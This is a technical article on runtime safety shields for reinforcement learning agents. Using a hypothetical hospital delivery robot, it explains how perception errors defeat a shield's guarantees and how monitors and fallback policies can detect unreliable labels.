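# Detecting when a safety shield's learned labels can no longer be trusted, and falling back to a conservative policy

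## How a shield depends on its labels

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. It may try harmful actions while learning, and there is no guarantee that it will avoid them once trained. A shield is a runtime component that permits only actions from which the agent can still follow a given safety rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) built shields using formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems. A designer states the rule and supplies a coarse model of the environment, and a program works out in advance which actions to block. The agent can be a neural network of any size, because the proof doesn't depend on its inner workings.

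Shields work well when their assumptions hold. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated parcel delivery in which a second drone tried to hit a shielded one. The shielded drone never collided with it, even during training, and settled on a good policy in a fraction of the time an unshielded drone needed.

A shield's safety rules refer to facts such as "the floor is wet". Outside a simulator, a robot often relies on a learned detector to establish these facts, such as an image classifier that takes input from a camera. A detector can be confidently wrong, especially in surroundings unlike those it was trained on. Anyone who moves a shielded robot into a new building therefore needs a way to tell when the detector is no longer reliable, and a cautious policy for the robot to follow from then on.

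### Propositions, labels and the safety automaton

A safety rule refers to yes/no facts about the current situation, called propositions. At each moment, the labelling function takes the situation and returns the set of propositions that are true, which is called the label. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a car at a junction. Engineers can write down exactly what the car should do there, but the car has to detect whether a pedestrian is crossing and what colour the light is using cameras and laser scanners, which have noisy readings and obstructed views. They conclude that real labelling functions are "by necessity, noisy and uncertain".

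A made-up case will serve as the running illustration. A delivery robot works in a hospital under the rule "after crossing a wet floor, do not enter a ward until the wheels are dry". The rule needs three propositions: *wet* (the robot is crossing a wet floor), *dry* (the wheels have finished drying) and *ward* (the robot is entering a ward). In linear temporal logic, the usual notation for such rules, it reads

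G( wet → X( ¬ward W dry ) )

where G stands for "at every step", X for "from the next step on", and W for "until, if ever".

A single camera image can't show whether the robot is obeying this rule, because the rule depends on whether the robot crossed a spill some minutes before reaching the ward door. A safety automaton keeps track of this history. It is a finite-state machine that takes in one label per step and enters a bad state when the rule is broken. A small machine is enough because every breach of a safety rule shows up after finitely many steps. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) recall in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that any such rule has a finite automaton that accepts exactly the sequences that already contain a breach.

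The robot's automaton has a start state q0, a state q1 for "wheels still wet", and the bad state, which the automaton can never leave. For simplicity, at most one proposition holds at a time. From q0, *wet* leads to q1. From q1, *dry* leads back to q0 and *ward* leads to the bad state. Every other label leaves the state unchanged, so a robot in q0 may enter any number of wards. The next state is δ(q, L(s)), where q is the current automaton state, s is the situation, L is the labelling function and δ is the transition table.

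A program can learn this machine from a teacher's answers, so nobody has to write it by hand. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that generates candidate automata, asks the teacher either whether a particular run is acceptable or which of two runs is better, and drops the candidates that conflict with the answer, repeating this until one is left. One of the paper's test rules has the same structure as the hospital rule: a robot that has been on water tiles must visit a dryer tile before it goes to a recharging tile. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) presents a related method that uses comparisons between sequences instead of yes/no judgements on single ones. People can then reuse the learned automaton, and Shah and colleagues list easy transfer between environments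 as an advantage of formal rules. A learned automaton can be wrong, but here we assume it is correct, so any failure must come from somewhere else.

### From the rule to the permitted actions

On its own, the automaton reaches its bad state only when the robot is already in the ward. To block an action beforehand, the shield needs a model of the environment that lists what may happen next for each situation and action, with or without probabilities. Combining this model with the automaton gives the product, whose states are pairs (s, q) of a situation and an automaton state. When the robot acts and the situation changes to s′, the pair changes to (s′, δ(q, L(s′))). Never breaking the rule then means never following a path through the product's graph to a pair that contains the bad state.

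Könighofer and colleagues explain how to answer it by working backwards. Mark every pair that contains the bad state. Then mark every pair from which, whatever the agent does, the environment can bring about a pair with a mark. Repeat until nothing changes. The pairs without a mark form what game theorists call the winning region, W, and the time this takes grows only linearly with the size of the graph. The shield then permits

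{ a : (s′, δ(q, L(s′))) ∈ W for every s′ that the model allows after action a }

On a small map of the hospital, a corridor that may have a spill leads to a junction. From there the robot can turn into an alcove with a drying mat or enter an airlock that opens into the ward. The airlock has one-way doors, the robot may not stop inside, and in the model its floor is always dry. The backward computation marks the pair (airlock, q1) because the robot can only continue into the ward with wet wheels. It does not mark (junction, q1) because the robot can still use the mat. So at the junction in q1, the shield permits the move to the mat and blocks the move into the airlock, one move before the ward door.

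Looking ahead like this distinguishes a shield from a plain check on the current action. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres, fills at up to 2 litres a second, and has a valve that must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could overfill the tank. But the shield needs an accurate reading of the current level to predict this. If the gauge shows 93 litres when the tank holds 98, the shield allows the valve to open and the tank can overflow.

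If the model is probabilistic, the designer replaces "never" with a threshold, and the shield permits an action if the agent could still keep the probability of reaching a bad state below that threshold by acting as safely as possible afterwards. In both cases, the heavy computation happens offline. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the work to three steps in software: generate the model from a gridworld environment, compute the risk of each action in each state, and wrap the environment so that the agent receives a yes/no mask over its actions at every step. Identifying the bad states is not a problem in a gridworld, because the program that draws hazards such as lava also stores their coordinates.

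A hospital has no such list of spills, so the robot has to update its automaton state with the detector's estimate of L. The shield's table, however, was computed assuming that L was exact.

### One missed label

The table shows two runs of the example in the same wet corridor, one with correct labels and one with a detector that misses the spill. The robot's position is always known, and the agent heads for the ward whenever the shield allows it.

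| Step | Correct labels | One missed "wet" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start of corridor, no label, q0 | Start of corridor, no label, q0 |
| 1 | Spill, label *wet*, q1 | Spill, no label, stays in q0 |
| 2 | Junction, q1: airlock blocked, mat permitted | Junction, q0: airlock permitted |
| 3 | Mat, label *dry*, q0 | Airlock, no label, q0 |
| 4 | Junction, q0: airlock permitted | Ward, label *ward*, stays in q0 |
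| 5 | Airlock, no label, q0 | |
| 6 | Ward, label *ward*, stays in q0 | |

Because the label was missed, the robot enters the ward with wet wheels, and the shield detects no fault. The model allows the corridor to be wet on one day and dry on the next, so a report of "not wet" is consistent with it. Every automaton transition is legal, and the list of permitted actions is never empty. The robot's arrival in the ward triggers no alarm either, since *ward* is harmless in q0. The shield's log would therefore show a compliant delivery.

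The opposite mistake is cheap. Suppose the floor is dry and the detector reports *wet*. The automaton moves to q1, the shield blocks the airlock, the robot goes to the mat, picks up the label *dry* and carries on. The hospital has lost two moves. (It loses more if the mat is out of order or the detector cannot recognise dry wheels, because then the robot waits outside indefinitely, and an urgent delivery waits with it.)

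False labels can be as dangerous as missed ones. A false *dry* takes the automaton from q1 back to q0 while the wheels are still wet, and the shield opens the airlock just as it did after the missed *wet*. The danger depends on whether the error moves the automaton towards a state in which the shield permits more than the facts justify or one in which it permits less. Li and colleagues give an example of a false positive that errs on the permissive side. Their mining robot must dig up gold and bring it to a depot. At one cell that really holds iron pyrite, the robot estimates the probability of gold at 0.6. A method that rounds this up to "gold" advances the task automaton, and the robot can set off for the depot with worthless ore. The error also carries into later steps, since each state of the automaton is computed from the one before.

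Some label errors contradict the model, but whether the shield catches them depends on its design. If the detector reports *wet* inside the airlock, for example, the model rules that out. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues only has to work in environments that conform to the model, so their construction counts any observation outside it as a win for the agent. They merge all such situations into one "paradise state" from which the agent can never lose, and from then on the shield blocks nothing. A probabilistic shield that scores every pair directly does the reverse. At (airlock, q1) it finds no action below the threshold, so it permits no action at all, and the robot is in a stuck state. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, suggest treating a stuck state as an early warning and a reason to end autonomous control. That is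 sensible, but it helps only with errors that leave the shield too few options, so it would not catch the missed spill, which left too many.

### What the guarantee is conditional on

Alshiekh and colleagues prove a guarantee about labelled sequences. In every run that the agent, shield and environment can produce together, the sequence of labels and actions satisfies the automaton, unless the environment has first departed from the model. In the right-hand column of the table, the labels were nothing, nothing, nothing, nothing, *ward*. That sequence obeys the rule, so the guarantee held even though the ward floor was wet.

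A robot that starts in the winning region and takes only permitted actions never breaks the rule, provided that the environment does only what the model allows, the automaton enters its bad state exactly when the rule is broken, and every label is correct. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep an agent out of every state that the model marks as a collision, but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) limits its guarantee to environments that are "compatible" with the shield. Among other things, a compatible environment's real measurements must follow the probabilities given in the shield's specification.

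Probabilistic shields require the same conditions but give a weaker guarantee. Scarbro and colleagues prove that if an agent has perfect perception, starts in a safe state and never reaches a stuck state, its chance of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, where λ is the risk that the shield tolerates per action. Over 100 steps, this bound is about 63 per cent when λ is 0.01 and just under 10 per cent when λ is 0.001. The actual risk may be far lower, but the bound does not include the additional risk from perception errors.

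Researchers have relaxed some of these conditions more than others. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do not require known transition probabilities. They estimate a range for each probability from samples and build a shield that is safe, with high confidence, for every value in those ranges. They use the same labelling function for the estimated model as for the exact one. Reward machines are automata of the same kind that give reward instead of flagging danger. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) report that most methods for learning these machines similarly assume an oracle that detects every event perfectly. Some shields, such as the one built by Scarbro and colleagues, allow for perception errors, but they need their own assumptions about how the errors behave.

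When a robot changes buildings, the condition most at risk is the agreement between labels and facts. The rule about wet wheels is the same in every hospital, and an engineer can redraw the map from a floor plan. But if the detector learned what a spill looks like on matt vinyl, it may mistake dry polished stone for wet, or wet for dry. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) calls this deployment shift, meaning a change in how often each true situation produces each detector output. The paper distinguishes it from the milder case in which the robot only visits some places more often than before, which leaves the detector's error rate in each situation unchanged.

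### A check from outside the shield

Könighofer and colleagues advise defining a fallback, such as braking or landing, for a system that is outside the winning region. This does not help the hospital robot, because the test for being outside the region uses the automaton state, which comes from the labels. After the missed spill, the automaton state still places the robot well inside the winning region, so the fallback does not start.

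The trigger for the fallback has to draw on evidence other than the labels themselves. A monitor can provide it by scoring each input to the detector, or a stretch of inputs, and raising an alarm when the labels look unreliable. The alarm hands control to a fallback policy, a conservative controller that does not depend on the suspect labels. This arrangement resembles the simplex architecture in control engineering, in which a simple trusted controller stands by to take over from a complex one. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes shielding itself as a counterpart to that architecture.

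In the hospital, the monitor might compare the camera's images with those the detector learned from. On an alarm, the robot would ignore the labels *wet* and *dry*, act as if its wheels were wet, and wait at the junction for a member of staff. It can wait there for as long as necessary without knowing anything about the floor, and places like this make up the recovery set that a fallback needs. An alarm at the junction keeps the robot out of the ward, but an alarm in the airlock comes too late, because the robot can't stop or turn round there. If the detector reports a dry floor with high confidence and the monitor raises no alarm, a combination known as silent mislabelling, the robot takes the right-hand route in the table, just as it would without a monitor.

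## Deciding what the monitor should detect

A monitor that compares the camera's images with the detector's training images raises an alarm when an image is unfamiliar, but the danger to the ward comes from wrong labels. Unfamiliar images and wrong labels often occur together, because detectors make more mistakes on images unlike those they were trained on. But a monitor that checks only for unfamiliar images will miss some dangerous errors on familiar ones, and it will interrupt a good deal of safe work when the detector labels unfamiliar images correctly.

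### Unfamiliar images and wrong labels

Suppose the hospital robot's detector learned to recognise spills from photographs of matt vinyl floors in daylight. The table gives one case for each combination.

| | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar image** | A puddle on matt vinyl, reported as wet | A thin film of clear water on matt vinyl, reported as not wet |
| **Unfamiliar image** | A dry blue rubber floor, reported as not wet | Wet polished stone, reported as not wet |

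A perfect alarm for unfamiliar images would go off on the rubber and the stone, while one for wrong labels would go off on the film of water and the stone. A robot with the first alarm would therefore carry the film of water into the ward, and wait at the junction for a member of staff because of a dry rubber floor.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call the search for unfamiliar inputs out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and the search for wrong outputs out-of-model-scope detection. The scope of a model f is the set of inputs on which it is correct:

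D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

where Ω(x) is the true answer for input x. The scope belongs to one particular model, and retraining the model changes it. The paper argues that a safety monitor should aim at the scope, and that OOD detection is only a stand-in for it.

Part of the argument is that nobody can say exactly where "unfamiliar" begins. The paper gives the example of an image classifier that is right on 93.7 per cent of ordinary test images. When the researchers brightened the images in steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4, then 55.2, then 37.9 per cent. It is unclear whether the images at the first step are out of distribution, because they look different but the classifier still labels about four out of five correctly. Whether an output is wrong does have a definite answer, which anyone with labelled test images can check.

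### What a perfect novelty alarm would miss

The main experiment in the paper tests a simulated, flawless OOD monitor that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. Guérin and colleagues took three standard image collections as familiar data and paired each with nine sets of unfamiliar data. Three of the nine contained classes of object that the network had never learned, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are images deliberately altered in small ways to make a network fail. They used two network designs with each of the 27 pairings, for a total of 54 scenarios. They could simulate the monitor because they knew which set each image came from, and they counted how many of the network's errors it caught.

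The flawless monitor did best on new classes, where it caught a median of less than 93 per cent of the errors. The errors it missed were on familiar images. On altered images and adversarial attacks, it caught a smaller share of the errors and also rejected many correct outputs.

These percentages depend heavily on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. If a network is wrong on 6.3 per cent of familiar images and on every novel one, a perfect OOD monitor catches 94 per cent of the errors when half of the images are novel. When one image in a hundred is novel, it catches about 14 per cent, because most errors are then on familiar images. A robot in its home hospital rarely meets anything novel, so an OOD monitor would miss most of its label errors there. In a new building with stone floors throughout, the same monitor would miss almost none of the errors, but it would raise the alarm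 constantly.

The choice of target also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios. One of them, Outside-the-Box, checks whether the network's internal values stay within the range seen in training. Judging the monitors on how well they caught errors showed that it was clearly the most cautious of the six, but judging them on unfamiliar images did not. The target also matters when fitting a monitor. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images, and a monitor fitted on all 50,000 learns to accept those mistakes. When the researchers left such images out, the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught rose slightly, from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no loss of precision. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, adopts wrong outputs as its target for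 the same reasons.

Unfamiliarity can still be useful evidence. Researchers can judge the same monitor by either of the two settings. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many popular methods measure whether a classifier's internal features look unusual or whether it is unsure which label to choose, rather than measuring unfamiliarity directly. They also doubt that an alarm is always the right response to a change. If images come from a different hospital, the user may prefer a model that handles them to one that only flags them.

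### The competence region

The scope D_f is clearly defined, but a designer can't use it as a specification because it requires the right answer on every image, and a shield can tolerate some errors. Guérin and colleagues mention an alternative that fits better, in which a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a level the user sets. This definition applies to a set of images or a stretch of operation, not to a single image.

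The competence region applies this idea to labels, with a separate limit for each mistake. Let c stand for the conditions, such as the building, the lighting and the state of the camera. Let e_p(s, c) be the probability that the detector gets proposition p wrong when the true situation is s and the conditions are c. The competence region is

{ c : e_p(s, c) ≤ ε_p(s) for every proposition p and every situation s }

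where ε_p(s) is the largest error rate that the shield can tolerate.

Each true state needs its own limits because an average can obscure important errors. If one floor image in a hundred shows a spill, a detector that never reports *wet* is right 99 per cent of the time but misses every spill. Scarbro and Mangal also model perception separately for each true state, with upper and lower bounds on the probability of each detector output.

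Where do the limits come from? Suppose that one delivery in 20 crosses a spill, and that the hospital accepts one entry with wet wheels per 10,000 deliveries. After a spill, the robot of the earlier example goes wrong if the detector misses the water, or if it reports the water and then falsely reports *dry* at the junction. So

0.05 × (ε_wet + ε_dry) ≤ 0.0001

and the two limits may add up to 0.002, for example 0.001 each. The sum is safe even if the same glare on the lens causes both errors. A false *wet* in the corridor is cheap, so the hospital might allow one in 20. In the airlock, where a false *wet* can leave the robot in a stuck state, the limit should be far lower, or the shield should ignore the label.

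Checking a strict limit on error rate takes many test images. If a detector makes no mistakes on n independent test images, the 95 per cent upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n. To show that it misses fewer than one spill in a thousand, a tester must run it on about 3,000 photographs of wet floors without a miss, and repeat the test with new photographs for each new set of conditions.

Defining the region by conditions also changes what counts as a false alarm. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on a network that locates the runway in images of an aircraft's approach. One monitor used only the image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are). Another used the network's internal features. The network failed on 20.2 per cent of ordinary test images.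 The image monitor caught errors on 4.1 per cent of all these images and rejected correct outputs on 15.0 per cent. The feature monitor caught errors on 4.0 per cent and rejected correct outputs on only 6.6 per cent.

When the researchers added mild noise to the images, the network failed on 31.9 per cent of them. The image monitor caught every error, but it did so by rejecting 99.8 per cent of all images. Judging each image separately, about two thirds of those alarms were false. But if the designer's limit on the failure rate is below 31.9 per cent, the whole set of mildly noisy images lies outside the competence region, and handing over control was right. The feature monitor caught errors on just 3.9 per cent of the images. Under the heaviest noise, the network failed on 81.6 per cent of the images, and the feature monitor caught errors on 4.7 per cent.

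The monitor needs to detect both isolated errors inside the competence region and the moment when conditions leave that region. The feature monitor detected isolated errors with fewer resources but mostly failed to detect when conditions left the region, probably because the noise that caused the network's errors also distorted the features the monitor used.

### Daily caution or frequent alarms

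A designer can loosen the limits by making the shield rely less on the detector. Suppose testers find a missed-spill rate of 0.0005 in daylight, 0.004 under the evening lamps and 0.2 on polished stone. With a limit of 0.001, evening lighting is outside the competence region, so the robot waits at the junction every evening.

Suppose also that nine in ten spills happen during cleaning hours. The designer could make the shield send the robot over the drying mat on every trip in those hours, whatever the detector reports. Then only one delivery in 200 would both cross a spill and depend on the labels, so each limit would rise tenfold to 0.01. Evenings would be back inside the region, and only the stone floors would trigger the fallback. However, the robot would make two extra moves on each trip during cleaning hours, often when its wheels are already dry. If it used the mat on every trip all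 day, no error in *wet* or *dry* could bring water into the ward, and the hospital would need neither the monitor nor the detector.

At the other extreme, *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) observes that a monitor that rejects every input makes a neural network safe but makes it perform badly. Monitors can hurt performance well before they become that strict. Dario and colleagues also ran their two monitors with a third that checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the planned approach. On the ordinary images, the three together rejected correct outputs on 31.1 per cent of images and still let errors through on 10.5 per cent. The researchers conclude that the systems would not be available often enough for safety-critical use.

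### What has changed

"The environment is different" can mean several things, and a monitor that looks only at the detector's inputs cannot detect all of them.

| Change | Hospital example | Effect on label errors | Can an input monitor detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy | More trips through the basement | None within each situation | Only as a change in the mix of images |
| Deployment shift | Stone floor, scratched lens | Error rates change within each situation | Often, if it measures a property that changed |
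| New kind of object | Spilled hand gel | Unpredictable | Sometimes |
| New meaning | Disinfectant film now counts as wet | Old answers become wrong | No |
| New dynamics | The mat no longer dries wheels | None at first, but the shield's model is wrong | Not from single images |

Error limits set for each true situation still apply when the robot gets a new policy or a shield that changes its routes by blocking some of them. This is their main advantage over an overall accuracy figure. However, the situations must be defined narrowly enough. If "wet floor" covers both bright corridors and a dim basement, and the detector is worse in the basement, more trips there will raise the error rate for "wet floor" even though no floor looks any different.

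Deployment shift often begins with altered images. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Sena Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists two common sources: sensor faults, such as noise and shifted pixels, and outside conditions, such as fog and night. An input monitor can detect these changes if it measures the right properties. The image monitor in the runway tests did well against noise but poorly against one type of blur. At medium strength, that blur made the network fail on 38.6 per cent of images, and the monitor caught errors on only 6.0 per cent. A shift can also make a dangerous situation look like a familiar safe one. If the cleaners switch to a product that dries without a shine, a floor still wet with it may look just like dry vinyl, and the image contains nothing unusual to detect.

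Researchers use overlapping terms for new objects. Sena Ferreira and colleagues use "novelty" for an object outside the model's classes, such as a dog on the road when the model has no class for dogs. They use "semantic shift" when a known class looks unusual, such as pedestrians in winter clothes when the detector was trained on summer data. Other researchers use "semantic shift" for new classes. The distinction matters less for a shield, because its detector outputs yes or no. A classifier without a class for dogs cannot label a dog correctly, but a wetness detector trained without dogs can still correctly label the floor under one as dry. An alarm on a new object may therefore be false.

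A change in what a label means does not change the images or the detector's outputs. Suppose the hospital decides that a film of disinfectant counts as wet. The detector still reports "not wet" for such a film, as its trainers intended, but that report is now an error. No monitor of inputs can detect this, so whoever changes the rule has to tell the engineers, who must relabel the test images and measure the error rates again.

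Changes in dynamics affect the shield's model of what happens next. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, argue that for a reinforcement learning agent, "out of distribution" should refer to such changes rather than to sensor noise. Their detector predicts the next state from the current state and action, and raises an alarm when the actual state differs too much from the prediction. They expect no alarm for minor disturbances, which changed the reward by at most about 1 per cent in their simulated robot tasks. For the hospital robot, a similar check could reveal a slippery floor when the wheels travel further than predicted.

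### Errors that change nothing

Even a wrong label may not matter. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue that roboticists should judge unfamiliar data by the competence of the whole robot, rather than by the behaviour of one learned component. For a shield, this gives a simple test. Labels reach the shield only through the automaton, so an error is harmless if the automaton makes the same move as it would have made with the correct label:

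δ(q, L̂(s)) = δ(q, L(s))

where L̂ is the detector's label and L the correct one.

The effect of a false *dry* at the junction depends on the automaton's state. The correct label there is empty, because *dry* marks the moment when wet wheels finish drying. If the robot has crossed no spill, the automaton is in q0 and stays there under either label, so the shield permits both the mat and the airlock. If the robot has crossed a spill, the automaton is in q1. The empty label would keep it there, and the shield would permit only the mat. The false *dry* moves it to q0, the shield permits the airlock, and two moves later the robot is in the ward with wet wheels. A missed *wet* is serious in q0 but harmless in q1, where the automaton already records the wheels as wet.

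Some errors change the automaton's state without changing what the robot may do. If the only path from a spill led over the mat, the shield would permit the same single action in q0 and q1 until the label *dry* returned both runs to the same state.

A designer can work out the harmless errors in advance. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* for an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. They divided the aircraft's sideways position and heading into three ranges each, giving nine possible estimates. A program then worked backwards from the failures (leaving the taxiway or turning too far) to list the estimates that are safe in each true state. When the aircraft is well to the right and pointing further right, three of the nine are safe. Two of those are wrong but lead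 the controller to the same command as the correct estimate, a left turn. When the aircraft is equally far to the right but pointing straight ahead, six are safe.

The same filter can run during operation. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023) observe in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* that perception failures in self-driving cars are too frequent for an emergency manoeuvre at each one. An undetected car, for example, matters only if it is in the planned path. When another component detects a perception failure, their method constructs a plausible corrected scene and estimates how much riskier the current plan is in that scene than in the perceived one. On 100 simulated failures, it scored twice as high as the best existing method on a measure that combines missed dangers and false alarms. The corrected scene must include the truth as a possibility,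 which requires that at least one sensor or module got it right.

With yes/no labels, the monitor can easily construct the corrected scene by flipping the doubtful label. It then runs both versions through the automaton. If the shield would permit the same actions in both from then on, no alarm is necessary. The robot crosses a spill on only one delivery in 20, so the monitor could ignore any doubt about *dry* on the other 19. An error can even strengthen the right decision. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) describes a car that should brake because it will probably hit a traffic cone. A perception error that makes the collision look certain only increases the planner's preference for braking.

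However, the filter needs the current automaton state, and *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) warns that the robot's estimate of it can quickly diverge from reality. Suppose the detector's label for the corridor floor was uncertain, so the shield allows for both q0 and q1. If the filter uses only q0, it will treat an uncertain *dry* label at the junction as harmless. But a false *dry* would rule out q1 and open the airlock. The monitor should therefore ignore an error only if it is harmless in every automaton state the robot might be in.

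## Choosing a detector

A monitor raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold. Researchers often call the monitor an OOD detector, but here "detector" means the network that labels the floor. The score can come from the detector's output, its internal features, extra networks, or how events unfold over time. The source of the score largely determines whether the monitor can catch a single missed spill in a familiar corridor, a move to a building with stone floors, or neither.

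### How researchers measure a monitor

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad input gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. A perfect monitor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A bad input is an unfamiliar image in OOD detection and one that leads to a wrong output in failure detection. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses AUROC for failure detection, to measure how well a score separates a classifier's correct decisions from its failures.

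A second measure, the false-positive rate at 95 per cent detection (FPR95), is the share of good inputs that trigger an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of bad inputs.

Suppose the hospital's engineers score 120 floor images, of which the detector labelled 20 wrongly and 100 correctly.

| Alarm score | Wrong labels | Right labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 30 |
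| 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

There are 20 × 100 = 2,000 pairs of one wrong and one right label. The wrong label has the higher score in 16 × 100 + 3 × 70 = 1,810 of them, so the AUROC is 0.905. To catch 19 of the 20 errors, the engineers must lower the threshold to 0.5. At that threshold, 30 of the 100 right labels also trigger an alarm, so the FPR95 is 30 per cent.

The ratio of false alarms to caught errors also depends on how common errors are, which neither figure takes into account. If the detector gets one label in a thousand wrong, this monitor raises about 315 false alarms for each error it catches.

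Some papers define FPR95 the other way round. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) sets the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images pass, then measures the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. On the engineers' images, that threshold is just above 0.7 and 4 of the 20 errors pass, so FPR95 is 20 per cent instead of 30.

### Scores from the detector's output

A classifier's last layer produces one number z_c, called a logit, for each possible answer c. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

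p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest probability the detector assigns to any label, and the monitor raises an alarm when it is low. If the detector gives *wet* a probability of 0.04, it reports "not wet" with an MSP of 0.96. This score needs no extra data and adds almost no computation at runtime. It suits borderline images, such as a half-dried patch, where neither label gets a high probability.

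The energy score uses the same logits:

E(x) = −log Σ_c exp(z_c)

A high energy counts as suspicious. An image with logits 4 and 0 and another with logits 12 and 8 both have an MSP of 0.982, because the logits differ by 4 in each case. Their energies are −4.02 and −12.02, because energy also depends on the overall level of the logits, which is often lower when an image contains little that the network learned to recognise. A detector with a single output unit has no such overall level, so energy adds no information.

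MSP leaves out most of what the network computes. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) shows this for an image network whose second-to-last layer describes each image with 768 numbers, called features. A small change in the features can go in 768 independent directions, and MSP responds to only one of them. A floor can therefore look unlike anything in the training photographs while the detector's confidence stays high.

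### Distance in feature space

Feature-based monitors try to use the information that MSP discards. For the Mahalanobis distance, an engineer runs the training images through the detector, collects their feature vectors φ(x), and computes the mean vector μ_c for each answer and one shared covariance matrix Σ. At runtime the score is the distance to the nearest mean:

d(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

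The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to departures in directions where the training images hardly vary. Mahalanobis++, a 2025 refinement that Lee and Kang build on, first scales every feature vector to length one. Each image requires a small matrix calculation at runtime.

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the features of each answer form a roughly elliptical cloud. A nearest-neighbour monitor does not make this assumption. It stores the training features and scores each new image by its distance to the k-th nearest stored neighbour. This requires memory for the stored features and a search for every image.

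Shin and Kim combine a nearest-neighbour distance with MSP in a monitor called CANARY. It first removes the 512 directions in which the training features vary most, since MSP already captures much of that variation. In what remains, it measures the distance to the 100th nearest training image that has the same predicted label and that the network labelled correctly. It then converts the distance and the MSP into percentiles s_r and s_m, using correctly labelled validation images, and adds their logarithms:

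S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r

The best weight w on MSP ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 across networks. For ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the stored features took up about 0.6 gigabytes, and each image took about 50 microseconds longer to process on a desktop graphics card. The hospital's detector has far fewer training images, so memory and processing time should not be an obstacle.

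Distances in feature space suit floors with a new appearance, such as polished stone, provided that the detector's features register the difference.

### Ensembles and autoencoders

An ensemble consists of several detectors that engineers train from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. With M detectors that give *wet* the probabilities p_1 to p_M, and with p̄ as their average, the disagreement is

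(1/M) Σ_m (p_m − p̄)²

If five detectors all output 0.6 for an image, their average is 0.6 and their disagreement, measured as variance, is zero. If three output 0.98 and two output 0.03 for a second image, the average is still 0.6 but the variance is 0.22. All five detectors rate the first image as ambiguous, while their training data probably didn't determine how to label the second. An ensemble of five needs five times the computation of a single detector for every image, and it gives no warning when all five make the same mistake.

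An autoencoder is a separate network that compresses an input with an encoder f and rebuilds it with a decoder g. Engineers train it only on images from the home hospital, which need no labels. The score is the reconstruction error ‖x − g(f(x))‖². It tends to be large for inputs with patterns absent from the training images, such as sensor noise or the streaks of a scratched lens. Running a second network on every image adds a moderate amount of computation.

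The autoencoder's reconstruction error does not measure wetness, so the autoencoder may raise an alarm at a dry blue rubber floor that the detector labels correctly. A thin film of clear water changes so few pixels that the error may hardly change. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) also warn in *OOD-RL-Bench* that powerful autoencoders sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well.

### Consistency checks

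A label can contradict other information the robot has. Puddles do not vanish and return within a second, so a *wet* label that flickers from frame to frame is suspect. If the wheels slip on a floor that the camera shows as *dry*, one of the two sensors is probably wrong. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) uses a related signal in classifiers with several sensors, whose confidence degrades much more often on misclassified inputs than on correctly classified ones.

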